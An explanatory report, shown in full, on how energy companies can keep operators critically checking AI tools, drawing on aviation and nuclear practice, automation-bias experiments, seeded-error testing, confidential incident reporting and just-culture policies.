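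Boeing has settled most of the families' civil claims. Juries decided three others. They awarded $28.45 million in November 2025 and $49.5 million in May 2026, and CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) reports a third award of $29 million that August. In the May trial, Boeing's lawyer said the company disagreed with the family only about the amount of damages, according to TAG24's *Boeing 737 MAX victim's family awarded tens of millions in damages*. Two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash were still open after the August verdict.

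The Polish airline LOT had less success. It sued Boeing for $250 million in income lost while its aircraft were grounded, and accused the company of fraud. A jury found for Boeing in May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit*, 2026). LOT was in roughly the position of an energy company that buys a faulty AI tool and loses revenue while the tool is out of service. The verdict shows that a supplier's admission that its software contributed to a disaster may not be enough for a customer to recover its losses, though it wouldn't decide a case like the energy company's.

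### Levels of AI in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has divided AI into six levels according to how much the AI does and what it leaves to a person. The energy examples below are only rough equivalents.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Energy example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Provides machine-learning support | ERCOT's battery forecasts |
| 1B | Helps a person think through a decision | Equinor's well-planning software |
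| 2A | Completes tasks when a person asks | An assistant that runs a pump test on request |
| 2B | Starts tasks itself and negotiates with a person | An agent that moves maintenance dates and bargains with the planner |
| 3A | Runs the operation, but a person can intervene | Battery control software |
| 3B | Runs everything, and nobody can intervene | A battery controller with no manual override |

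EASA's scheme makes finer distinctions than NERC's three modes, particularly where the person and the software share the work. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) examines how assistants at the more autonomous levels might affect safety culture. No airline yet had assistants at level 2B or above, so Barry Kirwan, a safety specialist at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, couldn't survey people who worked with them. Instead, three experts went through the 48 questions of an established safety culture survey and judged how such an assistant might change the answers. Kirwan calls the result speculative, but it is useful for the problems it identifies.

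A pilot may be blamed for an accident after following bad advice from an AI system, or after rejecting good advice. Kirwan expects some pilots to protect themselves by agreeing with the system whenever the situation is unclear, and to be less open afterwards about any doubts they had. Being less open would damage the confidential reporting that aviation relies on to learn from mistakes. A control room operator would face the same choice if her company recorded every override but not the times she accepted a bad output.

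Level 2B appears to be a threshold, because an assistant that acts on its own initiative may lead people to think safety is its job instead of theirs. The experts also found about as many possible benefits as dangers. For example, an assistant could warn crew members that they were about to do something unsafe, so a junior wouldn't need the courage to speak up. But if managers used the assistant's records to check up on staff, crews would see it as an informer and stop trusting it.

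Overall, the experts rated the likely effect on management's commitment to safety as low. The 737 MAX is a reason to doubt that rating. Kirwan's analysis also raises the possibility that managers will come to prefer an AI assistant to people because they can adjust how much it emphasizes safety. A manager who wanted fewer shutdowns could reduce that emphasis by raising a model's alarm threshold, without having to persuade any engineers.

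The levels leave room for judgement. Kirwan expects stricter certification for more autonomous systems, which would give developers a reason to classify their products too low. Even without that incentive, the boundary between levels 2A and 2B is hard to place. In January 2024 he put an assistant that helps pilots choose another airport at 2A, noting that it could be 2B. The journal version of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), published in April, put it at 2B.

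### What differs in energy

Crew resource management (CRM) relies on standardisation. Two pilots who have never met can fly together because they have trained on the same type of aircraft, use the same procedures and know what the monitoring pilot should say. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX after the second crash because all had the same software. Energy companies run plants of different ages and designs, often with control systems modified over decades. Two refineries that buy the same AI tool may connect it to different sensors and train it on different records, so a failure at one may reveal little about the other. Each plant therefore has to work out who monitors what, and what wording shows that an operator is challenging a decision rather than asking about it.

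The people who need to talk are also further apart in an energy company than in a cockpit. A first officer sits next to the captain, but the technician who doubts a pump's rating may work in a different building from the planner who relies on that rating, and the model's developer may be in another country. At that distance, the planner and developer can't hear the pump or notice that the technician sounds worried.

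The other large difference is how much time people have to respond. The crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes. Some grid failures are faster, but the Marshall leak went on overnight and the corrosion at Davis-Besse for years. With more time, an engineer can get a second instrument reading or call a specialist. But a slow problem can also outlast the shift that first noticed it. A spoken challenge works in a cockpit because the crew stays together until landing, but a control room operator who has a doubt at 5 a.m. may go home at 6, so she has to write it down and the next shift has to read it.

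Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, and many airlines can share a simulator because they fly the same aircraft. American nuclear plants also train their operators in simulators, but FirstEnergy had none for its grid operators in 2003. A company with a single gas plant may have to pay for a simulator that no one else can use, and update it whenever the company changes the plant or the AI model.

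## How can a company make questioning routine, and check that it happens?

A simulator is one of the few places where operators can safely watch an AI tool fail, although simulator time is expensive for a company with a single plant. Warning operators that the tool makes mistakes is much cheaper, but warnings alone have done little in experiments.

### Training in which the tool fails

Skitka compared three kinds of instruction in the same experiment that tested pairs of students. One group learned that they could check the aid's directions against the other instruments, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The aid then gave six wrong directions, of which the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, but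 it still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong directions. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Showing the word "Verify" with every direction had no effect on either kind of error.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested training in which an automated aid sometimes failed. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system, which has some of the same problems as a process plant, such as leaking valves and defective sensors. The aid raised alarms for faults, named their causes and proposed repairs. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail. For about half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in an hour of practice.

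In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alert for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (22 and 18 per cent missed it). The warned group had apparently learned from the first missed alert what the others had learned in practice. An operator on a real gas platform may well learn the same lesson from a tool's first failure, but that could be too late to prevent an accident.

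The training didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. A company therefore has to rehearse each way its tool can go wrong. If a model monitors pumps, it should miss a failing pump in one exercise, report a fault in a healthy pump in another and identify the wrong part as faulty in a third.

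The students who rejected the false diagnosis had looked up 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses, against 49 per cent for those who accepted it. This suggests giving engineers a short list of the readings that could disprove each diagnosis. But a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed, so engineers also need to practise acting on contrary evidence once they find it. Ludvigsen, Equinor's head of organisational safety, gave the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority the similar example of motorists in eastern Norway who follow their satellite navigation onto ski trails and keep driving after they can see where they are.

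These results come from a very small experiment, in which the 18 per cent was two of eleven students. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it couldn't show whether the effect lasts a month. Two years later, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey helped write both papers, so the review was written with knowledge of the training experiments. Both conclusions can be true if training reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. Since nobody knows how quickly the benefit fades, a company would be wise to repeat the exercises and include a failure the operators haven't seen before.

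### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

A company can also require an engineer to write down her own judgement before the tool shows its output. She then has to look at the evidence herself, and any disagreement with the tool becomes visible. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function, because it forces a person to stop and think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and the doctor's "diagnostic time-out" serve the same purpose.

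*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. Some participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The researchers programmed the simulated AI to misidentify that ingredient a quarter of the time.

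| How people worked | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent, without losing the benefit of the AI's good advice. But people who had no AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. The figures combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. The participants were also crowdworkers judging food, and engineers already have more reason to think carefully. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered before seeing the advice, and their low rates of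 automation bias fit the idea that committing to an answer helps.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI most and most wanted to use it tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses between versions of a tool based on user preference could therefore pick the less safe one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports the same trade-off in earlier research. The designs that most reduced undue reliance often frustrated people, and too much interruption can increase mental workload and worsen performance.

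This is a good reason to use the measure selectively. An engineer who handles 40 outputs a day and spends three minutes on each judgement would need two hours. She could limit her judgements to outputs that recommend dropping a precaution, for example by postponing an overhaul, and let the tool order extra inspections without one. For a pump, a choice between "run", "inspect" and "stop" would be enough, because she can't reproduce a calculation based on dozens of sensors in her head. After a year, the company can also use the records to find cases where the engineer and the tool disagreed, and check which was right.

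### Answering for accuracy instead of speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Students who had to answer for something else, such as response time, did not improve in the same way. This makes sense, because people who expect to justify a decision have a reason to collect evidence for it, but if they expect questions about speed, they have a reason to skip the check.

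Assigning accountability did not clearly work on the airline pilots whom Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested. Pilots who felt more accountable did check more, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found the same link among students, but this is not evidence that assigning accountability works. Pilots know they will answer for a crash whatever an experimenter tells them, and control room operators are probably in a similar position.

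Managers may therefore achieve more by removing pressure for speed than by announcing that staff are accountable. If a maintenance department ranks its planners by how many AI recommendations they close in a week, a planner who stops to question one falls behind. A manager could instead pick a few decisions each month and ask what evidence the planner looked at. The company would close fewer recommendations, and it would have to accept that a planner who checked the right things can still be wrong. If the company judges planners only by outcomes, they may decide it is safest to agree with the tool so they can blame it for any mistakes.

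### Explanations and warnings

Software companies often offer explanations to prevent undue trust in AI, but an explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing. An engineer who can see that a rating depends mainly on vibration should be able to spot a rating that depends on a broken vibration sensor. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In *To Trust or to Think*, everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation, and most of them still followed wrong advice, though the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

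*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people performed with it. A company may still want explanations because its engineers need them to investigate faults or improve the model, but it shouldn't count them as a safeguard unless tests show that its own staff catch more errors with them.

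A warning that current readings fall outside the range of the model's training data is more promising in principle. If a forecasting model's training data never went below −12 °C, the software would warn the engineer at −15 °C. Unlike a confidence score, this warning doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its reliability. The engineer also learns when to be suspicious, instead of being told to be suspicious all the time.

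The warning can't catch every change, though. At the imagined regional electricity company, a warning based on temperature would have missed the effect of the heat pumps unless the evenings were also colder than any in the training data.

People would also learn to ignore the warnings if there were too many. Suppose a machine has 34 sensors, and each reading has a one in a thousand chance of falling outside its usual range on an ordinary day. If the readings vary independently, about 3 per cent of hourly checks would trigger a warning. One machine would produce less than one warning a day, but a company with 700 of them would get about 560. In practice, readings often move together, which would reduce the number, but someone still has to set the thresholds and review them as the plant changes.

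### Authority to stop and time to check

Engineers who doubt a model's output need a way to act on that doubt. US rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to give everyone on site stop-work authority, which is the right to stop, without fear of reprisal, any work that creates an imminent danger. This suits a visible hazard such as a frayed lifting cable, but an engineer who distrusts a model's rating of a pump can rarely claim that danger is imminent. For such cases, a company can add a weaker power that lets any engineer suspend use of the model for that pump. Colleagues then treat the pump as unrated until somebody has inspected it.

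An engineer shouldn't have to be sure that a compressor will fail before she stops it. Suppose that stopping it costs 100,000 dollars in lost production, and that a failure the stop would have prevented costs 5 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 2 per cent. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 stops would turn out to have been unnecessary. If a manager treats each of those 49 as an error of judgement, engineers will soon wait until they are nearly certain.

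A person who explains away a warning should not be able to restart the equipment without agreement from someone who has looked at different evidence. The evidence for this measure comes mainly from accidents such as the Marshall spill, where the staff who had explained away the alarm could also waive the ten-minute limit. A grid operator who distrusts a forecast can return to the previous forecasting method for the evening or hold more generation in reserve. Both options cost money, so she needs permission in advance to spend it.

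She also needs time. NERC warns that managers may fill the time a tool saves with other work. That would be a particularly bad use of the time, because competing tasks make people worse at monitoring automation.

A company can protect time for checking by putting it on the roster. If a tool cuts the preparation of a forecast from 60 minutes to 10, the company might reserve 15 of the 50 minutes saved for checking and keep the other 35, or 70 per cent of the saving. The business case for the tool should count only those 35 minutes. Otherwise checking will make the tool miss its savings target, and checking is the easiest thing for a manager to cut.

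### Trying the tool on the people who will use it

Equinor's abandoned control room assistant is the clearest example of a company finding a problem before it had to rely on staff staying alert. Rejecting a tool is easier while it is still in the simulator, since nobody has yet reorganised shifts or promised savings because of it. Equinor has not published how many operators took part or how often the assistant was wrong, so other companies can copy the use of simulator trials but cannot tell what standard a tool should meet.

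A trial can also show how well operators work with a tool that is good but not perfect. The company would run each scenario three times, with the operators alone, the tool alone and the two together, using different operators so that nobody sees a scenario twice. Some scenarios should contain faults that the tool misses or gets wrong. Without the first two runs, the company might credit the combination with results that the operators or the tool would have achieved alone.

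Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a fairly large improvement, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision.

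One set of experiments used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, and the results went in opposite directions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The pattern held across the whole collection. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, letting a person decide made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, so someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one would also be unable to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

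The experiments suggest that engineers are worst at reviewing a model on tasks where it outperforms them, which are the tasks a company buys it for. This is a problem if the company's safety case depends on human review. A person's check is more likely to help when the person knows something the model doesn't, such as the noise a compressor makes or a repair planned for tomorrow. A company might therefore do better to divide the work between engineers and the model than to have one review the other. Only three of the experiments did this. The combinations outperformed both the people alone and the model alone by 0.22 on average, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a loss.

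Average accuracy is also not enough to judge safety, because a reviewer who spoils several routine outputs but catches the one that would have caused a fire may be worth having. The individual results varied widely, and most came from laboratory tasks with systems that are now at least three years old. AI has improved a great deal since, so giving a person the final say probably now lowers average accuracy on more tasks. The 2026 experiments described in earlier sections confirm that people still accept or fail to correct wrong suggestions, but that is only half of the comparison. The company's own trial would be better evidence for a particular tool and crew than any of these averages.

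### What a safety climate survey can reveal

A company that has introduced these measures will want to know whether its staff really question the tool. Many companies already survey their safety climate, meaning what employees say about how safety is treated at a given time, but these surveys may not show this.

Survey results have some relation to safety. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) found that the two were correlated at US nuclear plants. Its authors worked for the NRC and INPO, which had promoted safety culture for years. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. It found that accidents and injuries were most strongly associated with group safety climate, the view of safety that members of a work group share. How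 safely individuals behaved depended more on their knowledge and motivation. Survey results are therefore worth checking crew by crew, because a good company average can hide one control room where nobody speaks up.

A correlation doesn't show that a better safety climate prevents accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), another meta-analysis, found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. This makes sense because people who have seen a colleague badly hurt will rate their employer's commitment to safety lower in the next survey. Money could also explain part of the link, since a plant that can afford new equipment may have both fewer failures and more satisfied staff. To separate these explanations, a company with many sites could introduce a measure at half of them, chosen at random, and compare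 the sites a year later.

These studies are also hard to apply to AI because general safety surveys ask about things like protective equipment and whether managers listen. A crew could score well and still accept every output from its pump model, just as BP's low injury rate was a poor measure of its explosion risk. Adding a statement such as "I would notice if the tool were wrong" wouldn't help much, because it measures confidence. It is more useful to ask workers when they last rejected an output, why, and what happened next. Their answers still depend on memory and honesty, but they describe events that the company can look up.

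### Why an override rate reveals so little

Many AI tools can record every override, meaning each time a person rejects or replaces an output. The share of outputs that staff override does not by itself show how critically they think, because very different behaviour can produce the same rate. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and staff override 20. The override rate is 2 per cent, the same as the error rate, whether staff caught all 20 errors or rejected 20 correct outputs and missed every error.

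| How the staff choose | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find every error | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| They are right half the time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| They pick at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 19.6 on average |

Staff who overrode outputs at random would catch an average of 0.4 errors, because each of the 20 wrong outputs has a 2 per cent chance of being picked. About two times in three, they would catch none, yet their override rate would look as good as a perfect team's.

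The company can learn more by checking which overrides were justified. If all 20 were, the staff are evidently not picking at random. But the company still wouldn't know how many errors they accepted. If the tool had made 60 errors, staff would have caught only a third of them.

How easily the company can find the other 40 depends on the tool. It can compare a demand forecast for tomorrow evening with actual demand the day after, and calculate whether overrides made the forecasts better or worse. But a pump that the model rates as healthy may run for months before anyone opens it. The company could inspect a random sample, but inspections are expensive and errors are rare. If it opened 100 pumps with accepted ratings and found nothing wrong, up to about 3 per cent of the accepted ratings could still be wrong, which is too imprecise to show whether the team catches all of the model's errors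 or none of them.

Changes in the override rate are still worth watching. If a team used to reject a few outputs a month and has rejected none for several months, the model may have improved or people may have stopped checking, and a manager should find out which. Setting a target for overrides would make the rate useless even for this limited purpose, because staff could meet the target by rejecting outputs that don't matter.

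### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the company plants in a simulator or test to see whether people catch it. Because the company knows which outputs are wrong, it can measure how many of them people catch, which an override rate doesn't show. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

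Suppose an energy company plants 20 errors and its staff catch 14, or 70 per cent. Staff who overrode 2 per cent of outputs at random would almost never catch so many. But 20 trials give only a rough estimate of the staff's catch rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, about 2 to 11 wrong outputs would get through per thousand the tool produces, which is a wide range for deciding whether a second safeguard is necessary.

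The number of trials needed for a given margin of error follows from a standard formula, in which *p* is the expected catch rate and *m* the margin:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

With a catch rate of 70 per cent and a margin of ten percentage points, *n* is about 80. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 85 per cent after new training, the company would need about 120 trials before the training and 120 after it. A small team that catches 14 of 20 errors one year and 10 of 20 the next may not have become less careful, because chance alone could easily produce that difference.

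The trials should also be spread over people and time. If one operator does all 80, the company learns nothing about the other operators in the control room. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, among students who hadn't seen a silent failure in training, the share who missed one fell from 80 to 22 per cent after a single surprise. Only the first planted error in a session therefore measures ordinary vigilance, because the surprise makes operators more alert to later ones. Sixteen operators who each meet five planted errors at unpredictable times over a year would give a much more realistic figure than four operators who each meet 20 in an afternoon.

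Most of the outputs in the test should be correct, because if half are wrong, staff will check more carefully than they would at work. The company should count the correct outputs that staff reject as well as the errors they catch. Otherwise, a person who rejects everything would get a perfect score. To cover both kinds of automation error, the test has to include false ratings that staff should reject, which measure commission errors, and simulated faults that the tool does not flag, which measure omission errors.

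Planting errors in live operations is dangerous because somebody may act on them. An X-ray screening system can reveal that an image was planted as soon as the screener responds, but a false pressure reading might lead an operator to shut down a pipeline or distract her from a real leak. Running the test in a simulator avoids this danger. For slower work such as maintenance planning, the company can put planted recommendations in the normal queue, as long as someone who knows about them removes each one before it becomes a work order. The company should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when. If they first find out after failing one, they may conclude that management is trying to catch them out, and voice fewer doubts.

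If the test uses absurd errors, such as a pump temperature of 900 °C, staff will catch most of them and the high catch rate will falsely reassure the company. The best errors to use are ones the tool has already made at that plant, including subtle ones that someone accepted at the time. The company can collect those only if the people who accepted them are willing to report it.

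## How can a company hear about AI errors without excusing recklessness?

In 2025 the Norwegian petroleum industry still had no criteria for reporting AI incidents. Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents and investigated none, and it had not seen companies keep systematic records of their own.

Little seems to have changed since. In autumn 2025, Bergh (2025) still listed the lack of clear criteria as one reason so little is known about the risks of AI. That October, Havtil held a workshop with operators and suppliers on using AI to learn from incidents of all kinds. According to Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents*, participants wanted a common set of categories for causes. But many companies were reluctant to share incident details for legal, competitive and security reasons, and the workshop identified no specific next steps. In February 2026,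 Lootz (2026), in *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, saw a need for more sharing and learning across the industry. Her list of Havtil's activities includes audits, research and work on standards, but no criteria for AI incidents.

Some companies would struggle to apply such criteria anyway, because they can't report errors in AI models they don't know they have. PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*, a Vietnamese news report on Havtil's audits, says many companies lack a full overview of the AI they develop, buy or use, including AI inside suppliers' products.

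Experience with other incidents suggests what the industry is missing. For decades, Norwegian companies and Havtil have investigated near misses that could have become major accidents, and used the findings to improve procedures, maintenance and training. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) argue that this contributed significantly to a fall in the risk of major accidents. All three work for Havtil, so they are judging a system they help to run. Better equipment may also have reduced the risk. But one of their examples is a study of gas leaks caused by poor control interfaces, which would have been impossible if companies had not disclosed the leaks.

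Criteria also don't help if workers are afraid to report. Havtil learned from the media about chemical exposure incidents at Equinor's Hammerfest gas plant that had not gone through the normal reporting channels. According to Offshore Engineer's *Hammerfest LNG Probe Highlights Working Environment Challenges*, Havtil found accounts of a culture of fear and a lack of trust in management, although recorded exposure levels were fairly low. The case did not involve AI, but workers who are afraid to report chemical exposure are also unlikely to volunteer that they trusted a wrong AI forecast.

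### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had descended too early because they misunderstood their approach instructions. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

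The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the job. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

The reporter fills in a form describing what happened, with a separate strip for her name and contact details. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone her with questions. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or someone else who can deal with it, without naming her. They then remove anything that could identify her and return the strip as proof that she filed a report. The anonymous account can go into a public database, where pilots at other airlines can read it.

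She also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that she broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- she broke the rule inadvertently
- the violation involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unfit for her job
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days

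Confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the name attached, so a pilot who flies drunk can't avoid prosecution by filing one.

ASRS reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. Those who fear a penalty have more reason to report, so the database probably overrepresents punishable mistakes.

An energy company could copy most of this procedure, but would find it harder to keep reporters anonymous. If three people work in a control room at night, removing a name from a report hardly hides who wrote it. A scheme shared by many companies would hide reporters' identities better. Whoever ran it should have no power to punish the reporters or their employers, which rules out Havtil. The companies' reluctance to share details would still be an obstacle. Participants in Havtil's workshop discussed using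 AI to extract causes and consequences from reports and anonymise them, so that companies could share the lessons without the full text.

### From condition report to repair

NASA can alert people to a hazard but can't make anyone fix it. Nuclear plants use a corrective action programme to rank, investigate and fix the problems their workers report.

Suppose a technician finds oil under a backup cooling pump that a model rated as healthy that morning. She writes a condition report, a short record of a defect or anomaly. Anyone at the plant can write one, and the threshold for doing so is deliberately low. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* notes that the subjects range from broken office chairs to leaks.

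A supervisor in operations first decides whether the pump could still do its job in an emergency and whether the law requires the plant to notify the NRC. Managers from several departments then rank the report by its importance to safety and assign it an owner. For a minor problem, the owner arranges a repair and assigns a code so that the plant can spot recurring problems. A more serious problem gets a short analysis of its likely cause. For the most serious problems, a team looks for the root cause, and NRC rules require the plant to prevent a repeat. The owner sets deadlines for the corrective actions, and someone later checks whether they worked.

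In this example, the plant could replace a seal, close the report and never look at the model. The leak and the healthy rating are separate problems, and the second may affect every pump the model monitors. The technician or her supervisor should write a second condition report about the rating, assigned to someone who can change the model.

Condition reports work well for reporting a leaking pump, but they usually carry the author's name, which makes it uncomfortable to report one's own mistake. The technician loses nothing by reporting the oil, while the engineer who accepted the rating earlier that day without checking the oil pressure has more to fear. A company needs to hear from both, so it has to decide in advance how it will treat the engineer.

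### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness. The psychologist James Reason argued for it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). People hide their mistakes if a company punishes every one, but if it promises never to punish anyone, staff see reckless colleagues go unpunished and stop taking the policy seriously.

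David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed a version that many hospitals use. It distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. An error is unintended, such as misreading a gauge. At-risk behaviour is a choice, such as skipping a check, by someone who doesn't see the danger or believes the shortcut is justified. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk. Marx advises consoling the person who made an error, coaching the one who took the shortcut and punishing the reckless one.

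Reason also recommended the substitution test, which he took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston. A manager imagines replacing the person who made the error with someone who has the same training and experience, in the same situation and with only the information available at the time. If the replacement might well have done the same, blaming the original person is inappropriate.

The test is easy to apply badly because the manager already knows how things turned out. With an AI tool, the company can often check how other engineers would respond by showing the same screen, mixed in with ordinary outputs, to several who haven't heard about the incident. If the company already tests its staff with planted errors, it may know how many of them catch an error like this one.

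Unsafe behaviour can pass the test. At Texas City, operators routinely filled the tower above the level set in the procedure, so almost any of them would have passed. When everyone takes the same shortcut, disciplining one person would be unfair and change little. The company has to find out why the shortcut became normal.

In *Just Culture* (2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objected that no act is reckless or honest in itself. Someone has to decide which it was, usually after a bad outcome and often with an interest in the answer. For Dekker, who draws the line between the two therefore matters more than where it is drawn. This is a serious problem for AI tools, because a manager who bought the model and promised savings from it would rather hear that an engineer was careless than that the model is poor.

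Dekker's objection is a better reason to choose the judges carefully than to have no line. The company could use a small panel that includes someone who does the same job as the engineer and excludes anyone responsible for the tool's budget. The panel could judge her decision on what she knew at the time, before learning how much damage followed. She should also be able to appeal.

The wording of a report can also prejudge who was at fault. DNV, a Norwegian risk and certification company, and Equinor have introduced a set of neutrally worded incident categories called CLUE. Oilfield Technology's *DNV and Equinor introduce the Event Learning Taxonomy CLUE* explains that existing categories often describe what people failed to do, which encourages hindsight bias. A report that says "Engineer accepted the rating; oil pressure was on another screen" identifies something the company can fix, while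 "Engineer failed to verify the rating" already blames the engineer.

### Four cases

Accepting a wrong AI output can be an honest error or something much worse, depending on what the engineer knew and why she acted. The same is true of overriding a correct output, ignoring a warning and using a chatbot the company hasn't approved.

| What the engineer did | Error | At-risk behaviour | Recklessness |
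|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong output | Misread a gauge while checking it | Skipped the check, as her team does when busy | Signed for a check on emergency equipment that she knew she hadn't done |
| Overrode a correct output | Mistook a harmless noise for a failing bearing | Rejected the output out of habit, without looking at the readings | Kept a machine running to meet a target, though she believed it was about to fail |
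| Ignored a warning | Missed it while dealing with another alarm | Assumed it was false because most had been | Silenced it although she thought gas was escaping |
| Used an unapproved chatbot | Thought it was the company's own | Used it to save time and trusted the answer | Used its valve sequence on a live gas line, knowing nobody had checked it |

An engineer who accepts a wrong output may have done nothing listed in the table. If she made every check the company asked for and the readings all matched the model's output, she made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. An override that turns out to be wrong is also reasonable if it was based on good evidence.

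To judge an engineer's decision to ignore a warning, the panel needs to know how often the alarm's earlier warnings were false. If 95 of the last 100 were false, most people would have begun to discount them, and coaching one engineer won't make future warnings more credible. The company has to improve the alarm or give staff a quick way to check its warnings.

Use of a banned chatbot is the hardest case to fit into a reporting scheme, because immunity under ASRS covers only inadvertent violations and an engineer who opens a banned chatbot usually does so deliberately. A company that copied this condition would give her a good reason to keep quiet, and might never learn that its staff were asking a chatbot about valve sequences. It could instead waive punishment for anyone who reports such use promptly, provided they did not knowingly endanger anyone or leak confidential data. If there are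 many reports, the approved tools probably lack something engineers need.

### What to put in a report of an AI error

"The model got the pump wrong" is not a useful report, because nobody can find the fault from it. The company needs enough information to run the model again and reconstruct the engineer's decision:

- the inputs as the model received them, including any missing or faulty readings
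- the version of the model and its settings, such as the alarm threshold
- the exact output and when it appeared
- what the person saw on the screen and what other evidence she had
- what she did, why, and what happened next

The record of an AI error should include the original inputs, because a company may later correct a faulty sensor reading in its database. If engineers rerun the model on the corrected data, it may give the right answer, hiding the error. The record should also include the model version, because a vendor may update the model before the investigation. For a chatbot, it should include the whole conversation and any documents the chatbot retrieved, since the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

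Software should save the inputs, version and output automatically, so that an engineer finishing a night shift only has to describe what she noticed and did. The company has to set up this logging before anything goes wrong. According to Lootz, when a company uses AI to detect equipment failures, Havtil asks about a function for logging errors, among other things. In *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 letter to the industry, the regulator also says it expects companies to make documentation of their AI systems available for audits and investigations. The letter's examples of relevant rules, which Havtil calls incomplete, include none on reporting incidents.

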